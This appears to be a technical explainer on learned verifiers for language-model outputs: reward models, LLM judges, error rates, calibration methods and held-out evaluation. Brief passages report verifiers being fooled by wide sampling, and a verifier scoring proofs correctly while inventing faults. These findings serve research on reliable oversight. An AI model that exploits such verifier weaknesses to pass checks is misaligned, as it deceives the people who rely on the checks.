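# Calibrating learned verifiers of language-model outputs, and whether the verifier should come from a different model family

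## What is a learned verifier, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A learned verifier is a language model that judges whether the output of another model, the proposer, is correct. The proposer receives a task and writes a trace consisting of its reasoning steps, any actions it takes, and a final answer. Researchers build these systems using problems with known answers, but the people who later use them have no answer key, so the verifier has to decide from the task and the trace whether to accept the output.

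For some tasks, a fixed program can check the output. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker is stricter still. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language whose core, the kernel, checks every inference against the axioms of logic. No human could read that much. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day later.

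Most of what people ask of language models is not in a form that Lean can read. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) argues for learned verifiers because formal methods do not extend directly to many of the areas where people now use these models. Even in mathematics, *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two research systems, Danus and Ansatz, that accept intermediate claims based on a language model's review, without a formal proof check. A learned verifier can assess almost any kind of output, but it is a statistical model like the proposer and makes mistakes of its own.

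### Kinds of verifier

The earliest learned verifiers for language-model reasoning scored finished solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to solve grade-school arithmetic problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the key. Then they trained a second model to predict the label. Given a problem and a candidate solution, this outcome scorer outputs a probability that the solution is correct. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, which helped about as much as making the solution-writing model 30 times larger.

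The labels were known to count a solution as correct even when it reached the right number through bad reasoning, so the scorer learned from some false examples. A process reward model addresses this by scoring each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model reads a whole solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct. To compare solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. With this model choosing among samples, their system solved 78.2% of a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, clearly more than with their own outcome scorer. The two verifiers were trained on different data, which makes that comparison harder to interpret, but step labels also gave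 better results when the team repeated the experiment at small scale on identical solutions.

Both of these designs produce numbers without explanations. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to write a critique and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 sampled critiques. In one of their examples, a man replaces a $60 cable package with a $10 streaming service and a bundle of two others that cost $10 each, less 20%. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A conventional scorer gave this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the bundle price and gave it 0.0015. One example picked for a paper is weak evidence, but the aggregate result points the same way. Using the generative verifier to choose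 solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

A verifier that writes a critique can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that takes a problem, a proof and a grading rubric, lists the faults it finds, and scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Rewarding it only for matching experts' scores meant it could get full reward for correctly scoring a flawed proof while listing faults that did not exist. They fixed this by training a second model to check whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score.

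An LLM judge is a general language model with a prompt and needs no special training. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) told each model that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer, asked it to reason step by step, and required it to end with "correct" or "incorrect". Such judges typically return a single verdict, while reward models return a score between 0 and 1, which makes the two awkward to combine (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025). Judges that grade on a scale are still coarse. When Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) compared attempts at command-line tasks in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a standard judge gave tied grades 27% of the time. They instead average 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, to get a continuous score from the same model.

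In 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that prompted judges usually did worse than trained verifiers on reasoning tasks. That may not hold for current models. On *FREA* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether proposed chemical reactions are feasible, Claude Opus 5 did better on average than every other verifier, even though it was given only a statement of the criterion. Still, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on feasible and on infeasible reactions) was only 68%, and guessing would score 50%.

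### What people use them for

The first use is choosing among samples. A proposer that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another, but it is hard to know which attempt succeeded. Kwok and colleagues calculate that a perfect selector with access to every trace on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, would solve 98.9% of its tasks. With their own verifier choosing, they reached 86.5%. Cobbe and colleagues found that adding samples improved performance only up to about 400 per problem, after which it started to fall. They suspected that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

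Verifiers also supply the reward when developers train a proposer by reinforcement learning. Accepting a bad answer during training pushes the proposer towards producing more like it, whereas the same mistake at the selection stage affects only one answer.

Finally, researchers use verifiers to measure accuracy where matching answers against a key is unreliable or impossible. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a single model for both measurement and reward. The model judges only final answers, partly because step-level verifiers have proved unstable and expensive for evaluation. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it circular to evaluate a model with the same judge family that supplied its training reward, and recommends a different judge, a human-graded subset or a checkable proxy. Shao and colleagues used their verifier to reward their proof generator,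 to help choose among proofs, and to grade that generator against models from OpenAI and Google. The last comparison is somewhat suspect because the same verifier had rewarded the generator. Their competition results are more reliable because human experts graded those proofs, including the ones that earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition.

### Two error rates and what follows from them

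Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The first figure is its true-accept rate and the second its false-accept rate. (Papers usually say true-positive and false-positive rate, and Balcan and colleagues call a false acceptance a soundness error and a false rejection a completeness error.)

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
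|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

A user who sees only the accepted outputs cares about precision, the share of those outputs that are correct. Here it is 540 out of 620, or 0.87. Without the verifier, the share would have been 0.60. Lu and colleagues call the difference, here 0.27, the verifier gain. It estimates how much a user gains from the simplest way of using a verifier, which is to sample until it accepts an output. Here that takes about 1.6 samples on average.

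In symbols, with *p* for the proposer's accuracy, *t* for the true-accept rate and *f* for the false-accept rate:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

verifier gain = precision − *p*

This is easier to see in odds. The odds that an output is correct start at 600 to 400, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies them by *t*/*f*, which is 0.9/0.2 or 4.5, giving odds of 6.75 to 1 and a precision of 0.87. A verifier that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often multiplies the odds by one, so it doesn't improve precision, however many correct answers it accepts. Lowering *f* from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the multiplier, whereas raising *t* from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth.

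Precision depends on *p*, the base rate of correct outputs, as well as on the verifier. Keep the two error rates fixed and change only the proposer's accuracy:

| Correct among 1,000 | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 600 | 540 | 80 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 900 | 810 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

On the hard task, two out of three accepted outputs are wrong, even though the verifier is the same. On the easy task, the verifier is right about 89% of outputs, but one that accepted everything would be right about 90% without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a verifier's usefulness.

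The make-up of a test set matters for the same reason. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their verifiers on eight responses per problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. That is a sensible way to estimate *t* and *f*, but precision measured on such a set applies to a proposer that is right half the time, and most proposers have a different accuracy.

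Verifier gain is also best read as an upper limit, which resampling can reach only if the proposer sometimes solves the problem. If the proposer never solves a problem, sampling until acceptance can only end with a wrong answer, and a pooled figure like 0.87 does not show this. Zhou and colleagues use a related measure, the share of accepted answers that are correct, calculated for each problem and then averaged.

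Real verifiers err in both directions, and by very different amounts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a language-model verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2% on a set of competition problems. They also cite a trained reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but threw out 39.2% of correct ones. Put both through the 1,000 outputs above and the lenient verifier has a precision of 0.79, while the strict one reaches 0.98 after discarding 235 good answers. (The wrong responses in the second case were synthetic corruptions, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

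Which of them is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Balcan and colleagues argue that false acceptance is usually worse, at least in high-stakes uses, because a system that accepts a bad step builds on it, whereas one that rejects a good step can ask the proposer to try again. By that standard, the frontier models in *FREA* look worrying. On one of its four sources of candidate reactions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected only 44.7% to 57.6% of the infeasible ones, so they wrongly accepted roughly 42% to 55%. Both gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so there was no threshold to tighten. If a verifier outputs a score, moving the acceptance threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct is a question of calibration and must be tested separately.

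All of these rates also depend on how "correct" is defined. If a verifier accepts a solution that reaches the right answer by luck despite broken reasoning, that is a true acceptance when the label comes from the final answer alone, but a false acceptance when the standard is valid reasoning.

### Checkpoints and families

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, and developers often start training one model from another's checkpoint. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then started the proof generator from the verifier's checkpoint. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined proof-writing and verification skills. In the final competition runs, a single model both wrote and judged the proofs, which is self-verification in the literal sense.

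A model family is a group of models that share a developer and, usually, pretraining data, architecture or starting weights. Same-family verification pairs a proposer with a different model from its own family, while cross-family verification uses a model from another family. Researchers decide for each study where one family ends and another begins.

Studies define a model family differently. Zhou and colleagues put Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba models, in one family, while Lu and colleagues put them in two. Lu and colleagues also separate base models from their post-trained versions, so a base Llama model checking a post-trained Llama's work counts as cross-family. Their "DeepSeek" family consists entirely of Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the outputs of its R1 model. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, treat named series such as Llama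 3.1 and Gemma 2 as families, with two sizes of each. *Judging the Judges* (2026) groups models by provider. One reason to group models, given in *Play Favorites* (2025), is that shared architecture or training data might give them a common way of evaluating text. If so, a study that puts closely related models in separate families will probably understate the effect of family.

The usual advice is to take the verifier from a different model family than the proposer. The case for this rests on error rates measured on a particular set of traces from a particular proposer. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false-accept rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the proposers it checked became stronger. How reliable are a verifier's measured error rates once the proposer changes, or once training starts to optimize against the verifier? And does the choice of family change those rates, or does something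 else explain the effect that some studies report?

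## When can a verifier's score be read as a probability?

A verifier can rank outputs correctly and still give scores that are wrong as probabilities. Suppose that 90% of the solutions it scores 0.9 are correct, as are 60% of those it scores 0.6 and 30% of those it scores 0.3. Squaring every score gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which keeps the order but makes all three scores too low. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes the AUROC, a standard measure of ranking that equals the chance that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one (ties count half). A verifier with a high AUROC can therefore be very well or very badly calibrated.

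### Which uses need a probability?

Choosing the best of several samples needs only a ranking. If a system draws 64 solutions to one problem and returns the one with the highest score, squaring the scores does not change which solution it returns. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that beam search, which extends several partial traces at once and keeps those with the best scores, also needs only a ranking.

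Some uses require a score to mean the same thing on different problems. For example, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, sample responses one at a time and stop at the first whose confidence reaches a set level. If scores are too high on hard problems, this rule stops too early on the problems where more samples would help most. Conventional reward models trained on pairs of responses suit such uses poorly because their scores are meaningful only when comparing responses to the same prompt, as Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) note in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

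A threshold can work even if the score isn't a probability. With enough labelled outputs, a developer can try many cut-offs and keep one with a tolerable error rate. Squaring the scores would move the cut-off, but the same outputs would pass. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for evidence when its judge's uncertainty is above such a cut-off, and passes the case to a person if that doesn't help. Calibration matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for example by accepting everything above 0.8 and expecting at least 80% of it to be right.

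Compute budgets are the clearest case. Let *p* be the probability that one sample solves a problem. Park and colleagues calculate how many independent samples give a probability *C* of at least one success:

*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*), rounded up

A 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 7 samples if each sample has a probability *p* = 0.5 of being correct, and 44 if *p* = 0.1. If the verifier scores the harder problem at 0.9, using that score as *p* gives only 2 samples, and the real chance that at least one is correct is 19%.

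### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score *s* and the label *y*, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *y*)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares averages instead. Sort the outputs into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share correct, and weight each gap by the share of outputs in that bin:

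ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |mean score in bin − share correct in bin|

Take 100 outputs to which a verifier gave only three different scores:

| Score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15, and the Brier score is 0.223.

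A verifier that gives every output a score of 0.52, the overall share correct, has an ECE of zero, because all 100 outputs land in one bin where the mean score equals the share correct. Yet it is useless, since it can't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Its Brier score is 0.250, worse than the previous verifier's 0.223, because the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE, but for this reason they don't use it to choose between methods.

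The Brier score has its own weakness on very hard tests. If only 1% of outputs are correct, a verifier that always outputs 0.01 gets a Brier score of about 0.01. A Brier score that low may therefore mean only that the verifier gives every output a low score.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized ECE and used it to show that the image and text classifiers of the time were overconfident. In 2005, researchers had found that the smaller networks then in use were typically well calibrated.

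### Three ways to repair a score

The standard calibration methods leave the verifier unchanged and learn a function that maps its scores to new ones. They need labelled outputs that were not used to train the verifier. Two of them work on the logit of a score, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is zero for a score of 0.5, positive above it and negative below.

**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one number, *T*. The best *T* is the one that makes the observed labels most probable. In the example above, it is about 2, and the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75, 0.55 and 0.33. The top two scores improve, but the lowest rises when it should fall. This happens because the verifier's scores were all too high, and temperature scaling can only move scores toward 0.5 or away from it, leaving a score of 0.5 unchanged.

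Temperature scaling fits only one number, *T*, so it needs few labels, and Guo and colleagues found it was often the most effective method they tried. But *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes how it can fail on a small set of labelled outputs. If the verifier happens to make no mistakes on that set, the best-fitting *T* is zero, which turns every score into 0 or 1. A simple safeguard is to require *T* to be at least 1.

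**Platt scaling** multiplies the logit by a number *a* and then adds a number *b*. Adding *b* can move all the scores up or down, which temperature scaling can't do. The best fit here has *a* at about 0.73 and *b* at about −0.63, which gives 0.72, 0.42 and 0.16. These are close to the true shares of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, but not exact, because a straight line can't pass through all three points. Platt scaling preserves the ranking as long as *a* is positive.

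**Isotonic regression** uses no straight line and requires only that the new scores never fall as the old ones rise. Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the second and fourth are correct, so their labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both the average of their labels, 0.5. It keeps merging neighbours until nothing is out of order. This can fit any rising curve, but merged outputs tie, which loses some of the ranking. With few labels, the curve also fits noise.

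On the 100 example outputs the methods compare like this:

| Scores | New values | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.223 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.75, 0.55, 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.211 |
| Platt scaling | 0.72, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.201 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Always the average | 0.52 | 0 | 0.250 |

These are errors on the same outputs that supplied the fit, so they flatter every method, and isotonic regression most of all.

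All three methods use only the score. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to a set of outputs, and 90% of those on easy problems are correct but only 30% of those on hard problems are. Each method changes all of these scores by the same amount.

### Process reward models and the chance of success from here

A process reward model can score an unfinished trace, so Park and colleagues read its score as the probability that the proposer, continuing from that point, will reach the correct answer. To estimate the real probability, they took 500 training problems from MATH and had each proposer write eight traces per problem. They cut each trace off after every step, had the same proposer write eight continuations from each cut, and used the fraction that reached the correct answer as the estimate. With only eight continuations, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 when the true probability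 is 0.5.

They tested six proposers with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was then the top small open process reward model on a standard benchmark. Its scores were mostly too high. They conclude that scores are more inflated on harder problems and with weaker proposers.

The paper's table supports the claim that calibration error is higher on harder problems better than the claim that it is higher for weaker proposers. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on AIME, a harder competition, than on MATH500 (500 MATH problems) for five of the six proposers. On MATH500, the weakest proposer, Llama-3.2-1B, had the largest error and the strongest had the smallest. But on AIME, Llama-3.2-1B had the smallest error, and R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most AIME problems of the six, had the largest.

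Temperature scaling and isotonic regression helped in cases like Llama-3.2-1B, where the scores were consistently too high. Both methods typically failed on AIME, as did histogram binning, which replaces each score with the fraction correct in its bin. The fitted corrections take only the score as input, so they can't adjust for how hard the problem is or how far the trace has progressed.

So they changed the process reward model itself. They replaced its output layer with one that gives three numbers, estimates of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability, and lightly fine-tuned some of the layers beneath. The loss for a percentile *β* compares the prediction *r* with the measured success rate *p*:

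- *β* × (*p* − *r*) if the prediction is too low
- (1 − *β*) × (*r* − *p*) if the prediction is too high

Training minimizes the average loss over the three percentiles. For the 10th percentile, the loss is 0.02 when a prediction is 0.2 too low and 0.18 when it is 0.2 too high. The loss is therefore lowest for a cautious prediction, with only about a tenth of the true success rates below it. Setting a compute budget requires this cautious prediction, because an estimate of the average would give too few samples to a large share of problems.

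These are the ECE figures before and after, using the 50th percentile as the new score:

| Proposer | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
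| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The AIME columns look spectacular, but I would discount them somewhat.

Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a verifier that always gives it scores near zero will have a calibration error near zero. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that gives every bin equal weight, so the few high scores count as much as the many low ones. By that measure, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME fell only from 0.458 to 0.399, which suggests the rare high scores remained unreliable.

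With the original scores and a ceiling of 64 samples per problem, the compute-budget formula allotted about one sample per problem on MATH500, so accuracy was barely different from that of a single attempt. With the calibrated 10th percentile, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 83.7% of the problems using 23% of the samples, compared with 85.4% using all of them. On AIME, the calibrated budgets saved less than 10% of the samples for every proposer.

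### Calibration belongs to a pair of models

With the original scores, the budgets were identical for all six proposers, because the process reward model is given the problem but not which proposer will attempt it. The proposers' single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 23% to 80%, so no single set of scores could be right for all of them. The probability of success from a given point depends on which proposer continues, and a calibration is therefore specific to a proposer and verifier pair.

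Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, therefore train a separate correction for each pairing. When percentiles are predicted independently, the predicted 90th percentile can come out below the 50th, so their method learns the whole curve at once and constrains it to increase. It cut the ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME from 0.770 to 0.423, which still leaves scores off by 42 percentage points on average. The initial 0.770 is well above the 0.508 that Park and colleagues measured for the same two models, so the two papers' results are hard to compare directly. Ma and colleagues add that their correction can't fix a process reward model that ranks traces badly.

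A verifier may need a new correction even when the proposer stays the same and only the sampling method changes. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) fits one Platt correction for random sampling and another for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option. For random sampling, the correction reduced the verifier's ECE from 0.095 to 0.021 without changing the ranking. However, pooled figures can hide larger errors in parts of the data. Two other confidence signals still had errors of 0.226 and 0.265 late in unfinished traces, although their overall errors were smaller.

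A finished answer is different because it is already right or wrong, and nobody has to continue it. But the chance that an answer with a given score is correct still depends on how often the proposer is right. Suppose a verifier is perfectly calibrated for a proposer that is right 60% of the time. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the starting odds were 1.5 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the same verifier is used on a proposer that is right 10% of the time, and correct and wrong outputs each keep the same distribution of scores, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and an output scored 0.8 has only a 23% chance of being correct. In this simple case Platt scaling can correct the scores exactly, because every logit is too high by the same amount.

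### Getting a probability out of an LLM judge

A prompted judge outputs text, so its user has to get a probability either by reading the one the judge assigns to its verdict or by asking it to state one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 490 pairs of responses, with the judge choosing the better response in each pair. The verdict probabilities clustered near 0% and 100%. Those that fell below 20% for the first response averaged 3%, but that response won 31% of the time. Across bins, the average gap between predicted and actual win rates was 27 percentage points for verdict probabilities and 12 for stated ones. Stated probabilities were still unreliable in places. Those between 60% and 80% averaged 69%, but the first response won 46% of the time.

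Judges can also be underconfident. Huang and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school arithmetic, the ECE was 0.87, although 89% of the answers were correct. Because only 11% were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.11 of the ECE. The rest, at least 0.76, came from scores that were far too low.

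They then trained each model to predict how strongly its own repeated samples agreed on an answer. This training needs no human labels and reduced the error to 0.17, but it teaches a model that keeps making the same mistake to be confident in it. Better calibration also sometimes came with worse ranking. For a small DeepSeek model on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, ECE fell from 0.132 to 0.043 while AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66, though the trained model was also judging a different set of answers.

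In a third approach, Agnihotri and Kapoor use a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer, trained for general decision-making, that returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. They show it a problem and a response and ask whether the final answer is correct. Because such models favour options in certain positions, they ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. They then apply Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers that four older, non-Qwen models gave to MATH problems. The fitted scaling converts a raw score of 0.8 to about 0.71.

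They froze this correction and used the judge's score as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller proposer. They also recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers the proposer wrote during training matched the answer key, but didn't use this in the reward. This let them measure calibration as the proposer changed. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a judge that was built on the same underlying Qwen model and used ordinary verdict probabilities.

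| On the proposer's own answers during training | Trained output layer | Verdict probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the proposer's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so there was no sign of the scores inflating. (Longer and harder optimization against a verifier is another matter, which a later section covers.)

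It is less clear whether better calibration improved the proposer. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the calibrated judge, about the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key, and to 75.5% with the comparison judge. The difference between the two judges is within the noise of a single training run. The training method may partly explain why that difference was small. It compares eight answers to the same problem, so it depends mostly on how the judge ranks those answers, and in 57% of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong.

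### Does a correction carry over to new problems?

Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction did not hold on hard problems. When they trained only on the 1,758 problems that the proposer mostly failed, the judge's average score was 0.28, but the true accuracy was 0.17. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. The base-rate argument above fits both of their results. Of the answers used for fitting, 36% were correct. The proposer was right more often than that on the full training set, where the scores were slightly too low, and less often on the hard problems, where the scores were too high.

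Whether the correction fitted on mathematics worked in other subjects depended on the judge. It lowered the ECE of the judge with the trained output layer in all four other areas tested, including science questions and code, but made calibration worse in all four for the judge that used verdict probabilities. Even the better judge was overconfident on code, perhaps because it can't run programs. Only 74% of the programs it originally scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs cut the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

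Afrin and Shihab studied this kind of transfer on a larger scale, with 13 judges and eight kinds of task. In their main experiment, eight small judges stated probabilities for a small proposer's answers, and the researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. Platt scaling transferred this way made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task. The pattern was the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best original probabilities of any judge they tested. Transferred Platt scaling made its probabilities worse on average, while a correction fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task improved them. The individual estimates are rough because each task had only 40 questions.

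They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. In one of their examples, a judge gives half the outputs a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75 on each of two tasks. On the first task, 25% of the low-scoring outputs and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. On the second, 75% of the low-scoring outputs and 25% of the high-scoring ones are correct, so every score is off by 0.5. Both tasks have the same spread of scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%, so a match on these measures doesn't show that the judge is calibrated on the new task.

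A correction fitted on other tasks can also make an existing threshold work less well. Afrin and Shihab accepted every output that scored at least 0.5 and assigned a fixed penalty for abstaining. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of outputs accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

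## How are error rates measured on held-out traces, and what can be guaranteed from them?

Before a verifier can accept or reject outputs, someone has to choose a score threshold and estimate how often outputs above it are wrong. The estimate requires labelled traces that were not used to build the verifier. It can be inaccurate if those traces resemble the training data more than future traces will, or if there are too few of them.

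### What has to be held out

The test set should hold out whole problems, not just individual traces. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on eight traces for each of 1,000 problems and tests it on two more traces of the same problems. The verifier may have learned that the answer to problem 17 is 42, in which case it can reject every trace that ends in another number without checking any steps. Its false-accept rate will be low on the test traces, but that rate won't carry over to new problems.

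*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) therefore splits its data by problem, with 30% for training the verifier, 40% for choosing its threshold and 30% for testing. Each analysis uses only one trace per problem, because traces of the same problem are not independent.

Proposers should also be held out. A verifier tuned on one model's traces learns what that model's mistakes look like, and another model may make different ones. A developer with traces from four proposers can tune on three and report error rates on the fourth. This measures how much the rates changed for one new proposer, but doesn't bound how much they will change for a fifth.

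The publication dates of test problems matter because benchmark problems, or close variants of them, end up in models' training data (contamination). A verifier that has seen the answers can reject wrong ones from memory, and it will do worse on new problems. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, note that checks for overlapping text can find some direct leakage but are of limited use against paraphrased problems. Using problems published after both models' training data ends is simpler.

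An error rate measured on the same traces used to choose a threshold or prompt tends to be too low. Suppose a developer tries 20 judge prompts on the same 50 wrong traces, and each prompt has a true false-accept rate of 5%. Any given prompt has only an 8% chance of making no mistakes on the 50 traces, but if the prompts' mistakes are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 makes none. The developer would then choose that prompt and report a false-accept rate of zero, though it would still accept about 5% of wrong outputs on fresh traces. Choosing among neighbouring thresholds on a single verifier causes a smaller bias in the same direction, because those thresholds share most of their mistakes.

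### How many wrong traces are enough?

If a verifier's true false-accept rate is *f*, the chance that it accepts none of *n* independent wrong traces is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The standard two-sided 95% interval puts its upper end where this chance falls to 2.5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

For 100 wrong traces and no false accepts, the bound is 3.6%. To get it below 1% takes 368 wrong traces, again with no false accepts at all. (Someone who cares only about the upper end can use 5% in place of 2.5%, which gives 3.0% and 299 traces.) A few mistakes widen the range quickly:

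| False accepts among 100 wrong traces | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 20 | 12.7% to 29.2% |

Repeated traces of the same problem provide less information than traces of different problems. If a test set has 370 wrong traces, ten from each of 37 problems, and the verifier always gives the same verdict on wrong traces of the same problem, there are only 37 independent observations. With no false accepts, the upper bound on the false-accept rate is then 9.5%.

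All these numbers are counts of wrong traces, which are rare when the proposer is good. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, finding 368 wrong traces requires labelling about 3,680 outputs.

These bounds apply to the share of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can be much higher on a hard task. Suppose a verifier rejects all 100 wrong traces in a test, but its true false-accept rate is 3.6%, the upper bound for that result. If the proposer is right only 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs, about 27% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

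### When the labels are wrong

Mistakes in the answer key matter most for good verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, and 2% of the outputs labelled wrong are in fact correct. The measured false-accept rate is then

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 2.8%

which is nearly three times the true rate. The obvious remedy is to reread every apparent false accept, but this can only lower the measured rate. A fair check also rereads a random sample of accepted outputs that the key marks as correct, since some of these may be false accepts that nobody noticed.

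Labellers can also make mistakes that favour the verifier. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, then had a person label a sample of its verdicts. The labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards agreeing with the judge.

Traces that reach the right answer by wrong steps shift the rates too. Take the running example from the first section, with 600 correct outputs and 400 wrong ones. Suppose that 60 of the 600 have broken reasoning, and that the verifier accepts 30 of these along with 510 of the 540 sound ones. The verdicts are identical in both rows, but the rates differ:

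| Standard for "correct" | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 540/600 = 0.90 | 80/400 = 0.20 | 540/620 = 0.87 |
| Right answer and sound steps | 510/540 = 0.94 | 110/460 = 0.24 | 510/620 = 0.82 |

When traces are labeled by their final answers, the verifier's 30 rejections of lucky solutions count as errors and its 30 acceptances of them count as correct. If people will use the reasoning, at least some of the accepted traces need step-by-step labels.

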